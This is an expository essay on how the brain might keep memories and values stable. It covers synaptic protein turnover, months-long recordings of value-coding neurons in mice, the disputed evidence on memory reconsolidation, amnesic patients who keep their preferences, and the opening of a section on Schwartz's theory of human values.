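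Memories could instead be stored in something that hardly needs replacing. Perineuronal nets are meshes of protein and sugar chains that surround some neurons. They are part of the extracellular matrix, the material between cells, whose proteins are among the longest-lived in the brain. In 2013 the biochemist Roger Tsien suggested that the pattern of holes in these nets, where synapses pass through, could hold very old memories. Learning would cut a hole, and even if the synapse in it weakened, the hole would mark where to rebuild it.

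Such a net would be the closest thing in the brain to a reference copy. However, the nets mostly surround certain inhibitory neurons, whereas the experiments on potentiation in CA1 concern excitatory ones. Also, a drug that blocks an enzyme for a day or two presumably leaves the nets intact, yet the mice did not recover their memory of the shock zone after the drug cleared. Tsokas and colleagues accept that lasting structures may help support memory, and leave open whether the enzymes' activity sustains those structures.

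The last possibility is that the memory lies in the pattern of connections among many neurons and does not depend on any particular synapse. Suppose two neurons share five synapses, each with an even chance of surviving the month. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. If the surviving synapses keep the two neurons firing together, Hebbian learning can strengthen new ones between them, so the connection can outlast each of its synapses. Similarly, the mouse auditory cortex seems to preserve relations between tones while the responses of its neurons change.

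Like redundancy in a population code, this kind of redundancy delays the loss, but something still has to make repairs. In the example, the neurons' own activity does this, so a connection left unused for years would be at risk. The blockers are evidence that the pattern of connections is not the only store, because they weakened synapses without, as far as anyone knows, disconnecting them, and the memory was gone. But a trace too faint to guide behaviour could have remained. Tsokas and colleagues retrained their mice on a shock zone in a new setting. Retraining them on the original one would be more informative, because mice that still had the old pattern of connections should learn it faster than mice that had never known it.

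These mechanisms could easily work together, with enzymes maintaining a synapse from day to day and the wider pattern replacing it when it fails. The self-renewing enzymes have the strongest support over the month or so that the mouse experiments cover, because blocking them after learning removes the memory. No comparable experiment has tested any of these mechanisms over the decades that a person can remember a childhood home or stay loyal to a cause.

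### The cells that stay

Nearly all of this replacement happens inside cells that are not themselves replaced. Most neurons in the cortex form early in life, never divide again and last as long as the person does. Fornasiero and colleagues found that muscle renewed the proteins involved in making DNA relatively faster than the brain did, probably because the nervous system makes so few new cells. The new neurons that join the olfactory bulb of adult rodents are an exception.

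A neuron that lasts a lifetime keeps its place in the brain and its general type, and its main fibre continues to reach the same distant areas, all without any special molecule. A cell that carries signals from the amygdala to the cortex will not come to control a finger, however many times it rebuilds its synapses. This limits how far turnover can rearrange a brain. But learning changes which of its thousands of possible partners a neuron responds to strongly, and these stable features do not determine that.

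Long-lived cells also have a drawback. A neuron can replace a worn-out protein using the instructions in its genes, but when a cortical neuron dies, the brain has no such instructions for rebuilding the cell's learned connections, and it usually can't replace the cell.

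## Neurons that signal reward and threat

Most cortical neurons live as long as the animal does, so a single cell could in principle signal how good something is throughout the animal's life. Place cells and smell neurons are only indirect evidence of whether this happens, because they represent where an animal is or what it smells, and an animal can keep track of either without caring about it. Other neurons respond according to how much the animal wants or fears something. Many of these are in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain above the eyes. Studies of brain damage have linked this area to choosing between goods.

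### Inferring value from choices between juices

In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how their laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis measures how much a mouse likes different juices. A thirsty mouse, with its head held still, smells two odours at once, one from the left and one from the right. Each odour stands for a juice, and a stronger smell means more drops. After about two and a half seconds a cue sounds, and the mouse licks one of two spouts to take the offer on that side. Its choices show how much of one juice it will give up for another.

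Call the juice the mouse prefers A and the other one B. If the mouse can have one drop of either, it usually takes A. As the offer of B grows, the mouse takes B more often, and at some ratio it picks each juice half the time. That ratio is the relative value, ρ. If one drop of A and two drops of B are equally attractive, ρ is 2. To estimate it, the researchers fit a curve to hundreds of choices. Leaving out any preference for one side, the curve is equivalent to

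P(B) = 1 / (1 + (ρ·q_A / q_B)^η)

where P(B) is the chance of choosing B, q_A and q_B are the numbers of drops on offer, and η measures how consistent the mouse is. With ρ = 2 and η = 3, a mouse that can have one drop of A or four of B takes B 89 percent of the time. With η = 1 it has the same preference but takes B only 67 percent of the time.

The ratio puts both juices on one scale. If ρ is 2, two drops of A are worth four drops of B, and the researchers can look for neurons whose activity varies with these values. Some neurons follow the value of one of the offers. Others follow the value of whichever juice the animal chooses, called the chosen value, and others follow the choice itself. These signals include both the inputs to a decision and its result, so the researchers think the neurons form a decision circuit.

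### Forty weeks of the same neurons

In *The representation of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex is longitudinally stable*, Zhang, Livi and colleagues (2024) followed individual neurons in this region for up to 40 weeks while mice chose between juices, about six times as long as the 2013 recordings of place cells. They compared each neuron's activity profiles across every pair of sessions and checked whether it encoded the same variable in both. They found high stability and modest drift.

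Their measure of resemblance was cosine similarity:

cos θ = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here x and y are lists of numbers that describe the neuron's activity in the two sessions. If a neuron's responses to three offers are 1, 2 and 3 in one session and 2, 4 and 6 in the other, the similarity is 1, because the measure compares only the pattern of responses, not their overall strength. This is useful in calcium imaging, where brightness can change for reasons unrelated to spiking, but it would also hide a real doubling of the response. If the second session's responses were instead 3, 2 and 1, the similarity would still be 0.71, although the neuron's preference had reversed. A raw score therefore means little without a baseline from unrelated activity, and it helps to check which variable the neuron encodes as well.

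The second check also has problems. When Livi and colleagues let their analysis assign more than one variable to a neuron, about half of the neurons had two or more. If two variables explain a neuron's activity almost equally well, a tiny change can switch its label from one to the other. A neuron can also keep its label while its response to a second variable changes.

The drift over 40 weeks was only modest, even though practically none of the PSD-95 in the synapses at the start would be left by then.

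Zhang and colleagues also estimated that the drift would not randomise the circuit within the animal's lifetime. Such an estimate requires extending the measured decline to the point where two sessions would be no more alike than chance, then comparing that point with how long mice live. The projection doesn't have to extend very far, because 40 weeks is nearly two fifths of a two-year life. As a hypothetical example, if a quarter of the similarity above chance disappeared in 40 weeks and the decline continued at the same proportional rate, 47 percent of it would remain after two years.

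Such a circuit would be far from random, but a readout with fixed synapses might have failed long before. The comparison with a lifetime also depends on the species. At the rate in the example, almost nothing would remain after 80 years. The estimate is therefore reassuring about mice, but it applies to people only if human orbitofrontal neurons drift far more slowly or something restores them.

Zhang's doctoral thesis, *The Encoding of Decision Variables in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2024), comes from the same project. Its abstract reports the same high stability in recordings spanning up to 20 weeks, but a projection to two years has to cover more than five times that period.

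### Same role, different juice

A neuron can keep its role in a decision while what it represents changes. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, showed that this can happen within a single session in monkeys. In each session, the monkeys chose first between juices A and B, preferring A, and then between two new juices, C and D, preferring C. Of 718 orbitofrontal neurons, 504 responded to the task.

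When the juices changed, most neurons went on encoding the same kind of variable for the new juices. For example, a neuron that had followed the value of kiwi punch now followed the value of apple juice. Neurons for the preferred juice mostly switched to the new preferred juice, and neurons for the other juice switched to the new second choice. The neurons kept their roles about as consistently as in control sessions where the juices stayed the same. Some neurons seemed to change roles even in those control sessions, which shows that the classification is sometimes wrong. Similar errors would make the mouse circuit look less stable than it is.

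In a further experiment, the monkeys chose between juices A and B, and then between A and a juice they liked better, C. Neurons that had followed A typically switched to C, although A was still on offer, and neurons that had followed B switched to A, so taste did not determine which juice a neuron followed. The monkeys' ranking of the juices seems to explain the switch, but the preferred juice also always came in a smaller range of amounts, which may have mattered too. Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine that individual neurons are very flexible but the decision circuit is "remarkably stable".

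These switches took place within a single session, so they are not drift, but they affect how to interpret the 40 weeks of stability. Livi and colleagues calculate the value of each offer from the relative value (ρ) the mouse showed in that same session. If a mouse's ρ rose from 2 to 3 over the months, a neuron that followed the chosen value in both sessions would still count as unchanged. The mouse could even come to prefer the other juice without any neuron losing its role. A stable circuit can therefore give the animal a lasting way to compare goods while its preferences change.

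It is not clear why the neurons keep their roles. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa suggest that a neuron's role could depend on its type, its connections or its layer of the cortex. Layer alone can't determine the role, because every group of neurons in Zhang's thesis appeared in more than one layer. However, neurons that signaled the value of a particular juice were more common in the upper layers, and neurons that signaled the choice itself were more common in a deeper one.

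### Cues that predict a reward

An animal can also learn what something is worth without making choices. Ottenheimer, Hjort and colleagues (2023), in *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex during reward learning*, taught mice that a reward always followed one odour, followed another half the time and never followed a third. Each mouse in the main recordings learned two such sets of odours. The mice licked more in anticipation when the odour made a reward more likely, so a neuron that controls licking could easily be mistaken for one that signals value. The team therefore first estimated how much of each neuron's activity the odours explained after accounting for licks and rewards.

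The team then compared more than 150 possible patterns of response to the six odours. A neuron that encodes value should respond in proportion to the chance of a reward, whichever set the odour belongs to. This pattern was the best fit for 14 percent of the neurons that responded to odours, more than any other pattern. They found such neurons in every area they recorded, including smell and motor areas.

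The researchers tracked 371 neurons in the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, over three days of training in eight mice. A neuron's activity on one day resembled its activity on the next much more than chance would predict, and a model fitted to the third day also predicted the first two. This shows that the value code lasts from one day to the next, but gives little evidence about whether it lasts for months, because drift can be slow. Even in the piriform cortex, a neuron's responses still predicted about half of the variation in its responses eight days later.

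Researchers have made longer recordings of a related kind of signal, which encodes an animal's choices. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* reports that neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of mice encoded choices between the left and right arms of a maze stably over weeks, unlike most of the strongly tuned neurons in the parietal cortex.

Reward signals can also be steadier than other signals in the same area. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic and stable hippocampal representations of social identity and reward expectation*, trained mice to lick for water when they met one particular mouse but not when they met its littermate, then reversed the rule so that the littermate signalled water. In CA1, the activity that signalled an expected reward persisted over days, whichever mouse predicted it, while the set of neurons that distinguished the two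 mice kept changing. However, the reward signal appeared only when the cues were other mice, not ordinary odours, so it is hardly a general signal of value.

Research on smell gives a similar hint. Schoonover and colleagues suggested that a steadier area downstream of the piriform cortex might store what a mouse learns about an odour. *Projection-specific Routing of Odor Information in the Olfactory Cortex* reports that neurons that send signals to the prefrontal cortex encoded whether an odour was good or bad more stably than those that send signals back to the olfactory bulb. This fits the suggestion, but the comparison covers only 87 neurons and three sessions.

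### A month of remembered threat

The prelimbic cortex also responds to danger. A team at the University of Iowa followed its neurons for a month in a study first published as *Learned and inferred valence arise from interactions between stable and dynamic subnetworks* (2026). One group of mice heard a high tone (15 kHz) that ended with a mild foot shock and a low tone (3 kHz) that never did. For a second group the tones were reversed, and a third group heard them without any shocks. The team tested the mice 1, 15 and 30 days later with both tones and two in between, at 7 and 11 kHz, and measured how long they froze. They recorded neurons in eighteen of the mice.

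Most of the neurons that were active in any of the three tests were active in only one or two of them. Yet in mice that had learned to fear the high tone, the population of neurons excited by sound responded most to 15 and 11 kHz, less to 7 kHz and least to 3 kHz on all three days. In mice that had learned to fear the low tone, the response peaked at 3 kHz, and in mice that had received no shocks, it did not depend on the tone. The gradient therefore came from learning rather than from the sounds themselves.

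A minority of neurons seems to have carried the gradient throughout. Neurons active in every session showed it from day 1, while those that became active after the training showed it on days 15 and 30 but not on day 1. Only mice that had received shocks had neurons with a graded response to all four tones, and the main groups of these neurons kept their response type across the month more often than expected by chance. In the parietal cortex, by contrast, the least consistent neurons carried most of the useful information.

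Two reviewers, whose comments eLife published alongside the first version, doubted much of the interpretation. Prelimbic neurons are involved in freezing, so the gradient might reflect how much the mice froze rather than how dangerous they took a tone to be. One reviewer wanted evidence that the team had found the same cells a month later. Both objected to the term "inferred valence", since a mouse that fears a similar tone may simply be treating it as the same tone. Both also pointed out that the mice learned from every test, because they heard the tones and no shock followed.

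The Iowa team changed the wording to "threat value" and added analyses. They estimated freezing from the movement of the head-mounted microscope and modelled each neuron's activity as a function of both tone and freezing. The tone had the larger effect in every group. Freezing had the larger effect in only 4 to 7 percent of the neurons that all four tones excited in a graded way. The tone's effect still peaked at whichever tone had come with the shock, which is good evidence that the neurons encode more than freezing.

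The new evidence on cell tracking is weaker. The centres of 99 to 100 percent of the matched neurons had moved by less than the width of a typical cell. But the software matches cells by shape and position, so most matches were bound to pass this test. The test also can't detect missed matches, which inflate the measured turnover.

The team argued that repeated testing had not simply made the mice unlearn their fear, because unlearning should have made them distinguish the tones less and less, and they distinguished them better with each test. That makes simple unlearning unlikely, but it also confirms that the mice kept learning, so some of the turnover may not be drift in the strict sense. A group of mice tested only once, on day 30, would show how much the earlier tests had contributed. The experiment does establish that a gradient of threat can last a month while many of the active neurons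 change.

### Choosing or learning

An animal compares the values of options to choose between them, and it learns by comparing the value it expected with what it received. In most tasks the same options are used for both choice and learning, so a neuron that tracks value could be involved in either. Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, separated choice from learning with a task in which rats choose one thing and learn about another.

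The rat first poked its nose into one of two choice ports. One opened the left outcome port 80 percent of the time, and the other opened the right outcome port 80 percent of the time. The rat then had to go to whichever outcome port had opened, where it might get water. At any time, one outcome port gave water on 80 percent of visits and the other on 20 percent, and these probabilities swapped without warning. A successful rat therefore tracks how likely each outcome port is to give water and uses that to pick a choice port.

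In six rats, the activity of 36 percent of the recorded units (single neurons or small groups of them) varied with the value of the outcome port. Only 7 percent varied with the difference in value between the two choice ports, which a rat would need to make its decision. The team also used light to silence the area in nine rats. Silencing it while the rat was at the outcome port made the next choice less well planned, but silencing it afterwards, up to and including the next choice, had no detectable effect.

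A simple learning rule helps to explain what the silencing did:

V ← V + α(R − V)

V is the expected value of a port, R is 1 if water came and 0 if it didn't, and α is the learning rate. If V is 0.8, α is 0.5 and no water comes, V falls to 0.4. The old V summarizes the rewards of earlier visits, so a rat that lost access to it during the update would still learn from the latest outcome but give less weight to earlier ones. The silenced rats showed this pattern. Miller and colleagues conclude that the rat's orbitofrontal cortex supplies expected values to a learning process elsewhere in the brain and does not drive choices directly.

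Experiments with juices suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex does affect choices. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reports that inactivating part of it changed the relative values of two juices and made the mice's choices more variable. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices under sequential offers* reports that electrical stimulation in monkeys has causally linked the offer values in this area to choices. Miller and colleagues cite experiments in which silencing the area did not change rats' choices between flavours, which is evidence against the idea that it matters only when the options are different kinds of goods. The results may conflict because the species differ, or because the area helps to revise plans, which would happen after the outcome in the rats' task but just after the offers appear in the juice task.

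The mouse experiment is the closest match for the neurons that Zhang and colleagues followed, and it favours the view that they have a role in choice. The rat results give reason not to assume that every value signal has such a role. They also show that a neuron can have a steady role while the value it signals keeps changing. The expected value of a port rose or fell each time the chance of water switched, so a neuron that tracked this value correctly had to change its activity too.

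### From juice to personal values

The mice in the 40-week recordings practised their task a great deal. In the laboratory's procedure, thirsty mice get most or all of their daily water during the sessions. The orbitofrontal neurons may be stable partly because the mice kept using them, just as daily exposure to an odour slowed drift in the piriform cortex. The Iowa mice had only three tests in a month, and many of their active neurons changed, but the two experiments also differ in brain area, microscope and task. An experiment could test the effect of practice directly by stopping the juice task for ten weeks and comparing the last session before the break with the first one after it.

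Some personal values, such as a parent's concern for a child, also get daily practice, but others get hardly any. A person may believe for forty years that they would shelter a stranger in danger and never have to do it. Recordings from a well-practised task provide very little evidence about how a brain keeps a value like that.

The method for measuring value doesn't extend easily to such commitments either, because it depends on finding a rate of exchange at which the animal is indifferent. Someone who would not inform on a friend for any sum of money has no such rate, so the formula for ρ gives no meaningful result. Personal values are also much more general than a taste for a juice. A concern for fairness applies to wages, queues and card games, including in situations new to the person. The neurons that Ottenheimer and colleagues found generalise a little, from one set of odours to another.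 But the team notes that apparent value signals may reflect motivation, arousal or how noticeable a cue is, and that the brain may not encode pure abstract value.

The recordings show that a brain can keep some stable record of what is good or bad even though its neurons drift and its proteins wear out. Orbitofrontal neurons in mice largely keep their roles for months, and a gradient of threat can outlast many of the neurons that were active when the animal learned it. This removes one reason to think that lasting human values are impossible, but it doesn't show what makes them last.

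In people, steady reward signals can also conflict with steady values. Someone who quit smoking twenty years ago for their children may still want a cigarette whenever they smell one. If the neurons behind that craving have kept their tuning since then, the commitment has lasted despite them.

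## Memories that can change when they are recalled

Many neuroscientists now think that recalling a memory can return it to a changeable state for a few hours, after which the brain has to store it again. Neuroscientists traditionally assumed that recalling a securely stored memory left it unchanged. If learned fears and cravings can change in this way, recall could alter what an animal or a person wants or avoids, and perhaps also a person's broader values.

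### Storing a memory twice

New memories are fragile. In early experiments described in *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, a second lesson interfered with memory of the first if it came soon afterward. In later experiments, drugs that stop cells from making proteins disrupted a memory if the animal received them within about six hours of learning, but not after that. Neuroscientists call the process that makes a memory durable in these hours "consolidation." They also use the word for a slower change, over weeks to years, in which some memories come to depend less on the hippocampus and more on the cortex.

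In reconsolidation, a recalled memory becomes open to change for some hours before the brain stores it again. A 1968 experiment, described in *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings*, gave the first sign of this. Rats learned that a noise came before a foot shock. Passing an electric current through the brain right after this training disrupted the memory. Doing so a day later disrupted it only if the researchers played the noise again just before the current.

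Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000), in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*, found the same pattern with a much more precise treatment. They taught rats to fear a sound by following it with a shock. One or fourteen days later, they played the sound again to make the rats recall the danger. They then injected anisomycin, which blocks protein synthesis, into the lateral and basal parts of the amygdala. In later tests, the rats had lost their fear of the sound after either delay.

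Rats that received anisomycin without hearing the sound again stayed afraid, so the drug had not damaged the amygdala or erased a memory that had not been recalled. Rats that received it six hours after recall also stayed afraid, so the memory had apparently become stable again by then. Most synaptic proteins last for days, so briefly stopping their production should do little harm to a memory that has not been recalled, whereas a recalled memory seems to need new proteins soon afterward.

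The effect depends on the brain area as well as the memory. According to *Protein degradation and protein synthesis in long-term memory formation*, blocking protein synthesis in the amygdala after recall impairs a learned distaste for a flavour, but blocking it in the insular cortex does not. The amygdala also needs new proteins after an animal recalls that it should avoid a chamber where it was shocked. The hippocampus does not need them in that case, but it does after an animal recalls a maze or a familiar object.

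### When recall opens a memory

Recalling a memory is often not enough to make it changeable. *Retrieval-Dependent Mechanisms Affecting Emotional Memory Persistence* distinguishes destabilisation, which makes a memory changeable, from restabilisation, which makes it stable again and requires new proteins. Destabilisation seems to need a prediction error, meaning a difference between what the animal expected and what happened. For example, if a tone has always come with a shock, playing it once without the shock may destabilise the memory, while playing it with the shock again gives the animal nothing to revise.

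When the tone comes many times without a shock, the animal stops reacting to it, which psychologists call extinction. Extinction usually leaves the old memory in place and adds a new one that competes with it. *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders* cites evidence that large surprises, or prediction errors, are also more likely to create a new memory than to update the old one.

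Experiments with midazolam, a sedative, suggest that only a narrow range of recall times may be useful. Rats that had received shocks in a box went back into it for one to ten minutes and then received midazolam or a dummy injection. In *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories*, Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues (2021) give the effects in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning that the drugged rats later froze less. The effect was 0.74 after one minute in the box, which was not significant. It was 3.63 after three minutes and 2.95 after five. After ten minutes it was −2.06, so the drugged rats froze more than the others. By then the rats had probably begun to learn that the box was safe, and the drug disrupted that newer memory instead.

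A memory's age and strength also affect how easily recall can change it. Schroyens and colleagues treat fear memories less than a week old as the standard case, since older ones are harder to destabilize, and strong training seems to protect a memory too. These limits are not absolute, since the rats in the 2000 experiment lost a fear that was fourteen days old. But the memories behind a person's deepest concerns are mostly old and strong, and a reminder of them rarely brings a surprise, so by these rules they should be among the hardest to change.

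So many conditions also make the theory hard to test, because after any failure its defenders can suggest that the memory never became changeable. Schroyens and colleagues tried seven times to repeat published midazolam experiments exactly. They succeeded only twice, both times when the original experimenter did the work in the original laboratory. Across 27 of the group's own experiments, with 324 rats, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to zero.

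Schroyens and colleagues then analysed 95 comparisons from other groups, covering four drugs, including anisomycin. Smaller experiments reported larger effects, and statistically non-significant results were suspiciously rare, so many failed experiments were probably never published. The researchers conclude that amnesia after recall is less reliable than the published record implies, and that no current theory can predict when it will occur. Their findings weaken the claim that recall routinely makes memories changeable, but don't refute the experiment by Nader and colleagues, which had good controls.

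### Unlearning a fear after recall

Most drugs that block protein synthesis are unsafe for people, so Schiller, Monfils and colleagues (2010), in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*, tried to change a recalled fear by extinction alone. A fear often returns after extinction because the old memory survives. They reasoned that if extinction took place while the old memory was open to change, the new information might become part of it.

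The 65 participants learned that one coloured square came with a mild shock to the wrist on 38 percent of trials and that another square never did. A day later, everyone saw both squares repeatedly without shocks. Twenty participants had seen the first square once ten minutes beforehand, as a reminder. Another 23 had seen it six hours beforehand, by which time the memory should have stabilised again, and 22 had received no reminder. The researchers measured fear by changes in the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. On the third day, fear had returned in the six-hour group and the group with no reminder, but not in the ten-minute group.

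About a year later, 19 of the participants came back and received four shocks without warning, which often revives an old fear. The shocks revived the fear in the 11 from the other two groups, but not in the 8 from the ten-minute group. In a second experiment, 18 people learned to fear two squares and received a reminder of only one, and their fear returned only for the other square.

Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, repeated the main comparison behind these results with 62 people in each group, and fear returned in both. The measured return of fear averaged 0.21 with a reminder and 0.16 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). This casts doubt on the earlier evidence that a single well-timed reminder could help to change an emotional response for a year.

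When the replication team applied the original study's published rules for excluding participants, they had to exclude far more people than that study had reported. Schiller's team had instead decided whom to exclude by judging each person's recordings. Leaving out people who never learned the fear is reasonable, since they have nothing to unlearn, but case-by-case judgements can create a difference between groups. Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020) reanalysed the original data and found that the benefit in the first experiment depended on those judgements. Under each of the consistent rules they tried, fear returned about equally in both groups.

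The wider evidence is mixed but mostly discouraging. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow and colleagues found a small to moderate benefit in people, although smaller studies tended to report larger effects. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered 242 papers and concluded that the effect has repeatedly failed to replicate. It also describes an experiment in which the benefit lasted at least 90 days, and two other studies with similar results over shorter periods. The procedure may work under some conditions, but nobody yet knows them well enough to produce the effect reliably.

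### Taking a drug when recalling a fear

Propranolol is a common heart drug that blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline, a chemical involved in arousal. Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet (2009), in *Beyond extinction*, gave it to people who had learned that a particular picture of a spider came with a shock. A day later, twenty people took 40 milligrams of propranolol and then saw the picture once. Another twenty took a placebo before seeing it, and a third group of twenty took propranolol without seeing the picture.

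The next day, the team played loud noises while the participants looked at the pictures. People blink harder at a sudden noise when they are afraid. The feared picture still made people blink harder in the placebo group and in the group that had taken propranolol without a reminder. It no longer did so in the group that had recalled the fear on propranolol, even after further shocks. But this group still expected a shock with that picture as much as the others did.

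This is the clearest human example of recall apparently changing a learned emotional response without changing a belief. The same laboratory later reported several more successes, some of which lasted a month, but also failures. *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation* (Bos, Beckers and Kindt, 2014) reports no reduction in fear among 44 people. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* reports another failure, though its participants had learned the fear only weakly.

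Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, tried to repeat their laboratory's earlier finding that a single surprise during recall makes a memory open to change. They found no evidence of an effect but caution that the result is not straightforward to interpret. In *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation*, participants showed less fear of the recalled picture than of one they had not recalled. Comparison with the placebo group showed that fear of the unrecalled picture had grown and that propranolol had not erased anything.

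Reviews conflict on whether propranolol helps patients. Pigeon, Lonergan and colleagues, in *Impairing memory reconsolidation with propranolol in healthy and clinical samples*, pooled trials in people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), addiction or phobia and found a modest benefit over placebo (0.42 standard deviations), which they called robust. Steenen, van Westrhenen and colleagues (2022), in *Updated and rectified meta-analysis shows no effect of propranolol versus placebo*, disputed this for traumatic memories.

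*Consolidation/reconsolidation therapies for the prevention and treatment of PTSD and re-experiencing* found only two usable comparisons of propranolol given with recall, covering 78 people. Symptoms were an estimated 0.32 standard deviations worse with the drug, but the margin of error ran from a large benefit (−0.93) to a large harm (1.56). With so little data, it is unclear whether the drug helps any patients.

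### Erased or out of reach

Even when a fear disappears, the memory behind it may survive. Kindt and colleagues acknowledge that their participants might have lost the fear memory or might have been unable to retrieve it, and that no behavioural test can distinguish the two. If the fear returns, the memory must have survived, but its absence doesn't prove the memory is gone, because researchers may not have found the right reminder. The same doubt applies to the memories that seemed to vanish when researchers blocked the enzymes that maintain synapses.

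One version of this rival account is called state dependency. People and animals often remember something better when they are in the same internal state as when they stored it. If an animal stores a recalled memory again while a drug is affecting its brain, the drugged state may become one of the cues it needs to retrieve that memory. The animal would then seem to have forgotten it once the drug wore off.

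The theory can be tested by giving the drug again, which should bring the memory back. Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues (2019) report in *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* that this has happened in animals with drugs stronger than propranolol. In at least those cases, the drug had not destroyed the memory. But state dependency can't easily explain the results from Schiller's team, if those results were real, because they used no drug. It is also hard to use either state dependency or reconsolidation to predict when amnesia will occur.

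Whether a value has changed depends partly on whether the memory survives. Someone who stops fearing dogs after a treatment, but would fear them again after a bad week, has not had a lasting change in reward value. If the fear stays away for thirty years, it hardly matters for that person's life whether a trace remains. Most experiments in people follow them for only a few days, so they can't show whether a change lasts.

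### Preferences without the events behind them

A woman who campaigns for workplace safety may trace her concern to an accident she saw at nineteen. If the concern still depends on her memory of the accident, altering or losing that memory could change what she cares about. The best evidence on this question comes from people with amnesia, because many have lost their memories of events but kept other kinds of learning.

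The most famous of them is H.M., whose surgeon removed part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form new memories of events, though he could still recall older ones and learn new motor skills. So a person can learn something without remembering having learned it.

The same is true of preferences. In 1985 the psychologist Marcia Johnson and colleagues tested people with amnesia from Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. The patients heard unfamiliar Korean melodies and later preferred them to new ones, as people without amnesia do, although they were poor at recognising the ones they had heard. They also saw photographs of two men while hearing a story that made one seem good and the other bad. Weeks later they mostly preferred the good man but could recall almost nothing they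 had heard about him.

Amnesic patients can change their preferences because of a choice they have forgotten. In a 2001 study by Matthew Lieberman and colleagues, patients ranked art prints and then chose between pairs of them. When they ranked the prints again, they placed the chosen prints higher than before and the rejected ones lower, much as other people do, although they could not remember which ones they had chosen.

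People can also know their own character without remembering events from their lives. A motorcycle accident in 1981 changed the personality of a Canadian man known as K.C. and left him unable to recall a single episode from his life. In 1993 the psychologist Endel Tulving reported that K.C.'s ratings of his own traits agreed fairly well with his mother's ratings of what he was like after the accident. He had evidently learned what he was now like, although he couldn't recall any occasion when he had behaved that way.

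The woman who campaigns for safety might therefore keep her concern even if she forgot the accident. But these studies involved few patients and measured traits or simple preferences. Knowing that one is quiet, or liking a melody, is different from caring about other people's safety. The patients also kept habits, emotional responses and general knowledge, and a personal value could depend on any of these. Their cases do show that losing the memory of an event need not remove the preference that came from it.

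### Renewing and revising what matters

Recall can also strengthen a memory. Fukushima, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancement of fear memory by retrieval through reconsolidation*, found that after mice recalled a place where they had received a shock, they avoided it more strongly, as long as the recall did not cause extinction. The strengthening required the mice to break down old proteins and switch on genes. *Repeated Labilization-Reconsolidation Processes Strengthen Declarative Memory in Humans* reports that repeated reminders improved people's memory for syllables they had learned. Similarly, daily exposure to an odour slowed drift in the mouse piriform cortex. A trade unionist who often talks about why the union matters may renew the memories behind that conviction each time.

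But recall can also introduce errors. *Controlling unwanted memories* describes a study in which people learned a set of twenty objects and then a second set two days later. Those who were reminded of the first set before learning the second tended to include objects from the second set when they later recalled the first. The review describes similar changes to memories of a museum visit. This evidence has its own replication problem, because van Schie, van Veen and colleagues (2017), in *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning*, could not reproduce a related effect with pictures in 96 people.

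If the brain does store a memory again from its latest recalled version, it has no reference copy for correcting the new one. The unionist could then retell the story of an early strike for fifty years and become steadily less accurate. The unionist's conviction might stay just as strong, or the story might gradually change to suit it.

Cravings are another possible target. *GABAB receptor modulation during drug-memory reconsolidation* describes an experiment in which people who had stopped using heroin recalled drug cues shortly before extinction. They later felt less craving when they saw such cues in the laboratory, but the experiment did not show that they were less likely to relapse. A change in craving need not change a person's commitment to staying off the drug, just as the former smoker can still want a cigarette and remain committed to not smoking.

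None of these experiments measured personal values such as fairness, security or concern for others, so they have not shown that recalling a memory can lastingly change them. A value probably draws on many memories and habits, so changing one memory might make little difference. Propranolol might calm the safety campaigner when she thinks about the accident without making her care any less about the people she works with. To find out, researchers would need to measure people's values before treatment and months or years later, and compare any changes with those in people who took the drug without recalling anything.

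## People's values measured over years

Some psychologists have asked the same people about their values repeatedly for up to 26 years, without giving them any treatment in between. These surveys are the most direct evidence of whether personal values last. Most build on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

### Schwartz's theory and questionnaires

According to Schwartz, people everywhere recognise the same ten basic values but rank them differently. He arranged them in a circle so that neighbouring values are easy to pursue together and opposite values tend to conflict. For example, someone who wants to dominate others will find it hard to treat them as equals. Nine of the ten values fall into four broader groups. Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, lies between two of these groups, openness to change and self-enhancement.

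| Group | Values in the group | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (caring for people one knows), universalism (concern for all people and for nature) | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Openness to change | Self-direction (thinking and acting independently), stimulation (novelty and excitement) | Conservation |

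"Conservation" here means preserving order and custom. Protecting nature belongs to universalism.

Schwartz's first questionnaire lists 57 values, which people rate from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Some people find such abstract terms difficult, so a later version, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, describes imaginary people, such as someone who is always looking for adventures, and asks how much each one resembles the respondent. Most people rate nearly every value as at least somewhat important, so researchers usually subtract a person's average rating from each of their scores. If Maria's ratings average 5 and she gives security a 6, her security score is +1. If she later rates everything half a point higher, her security score is still +1, because her priorities are the same.

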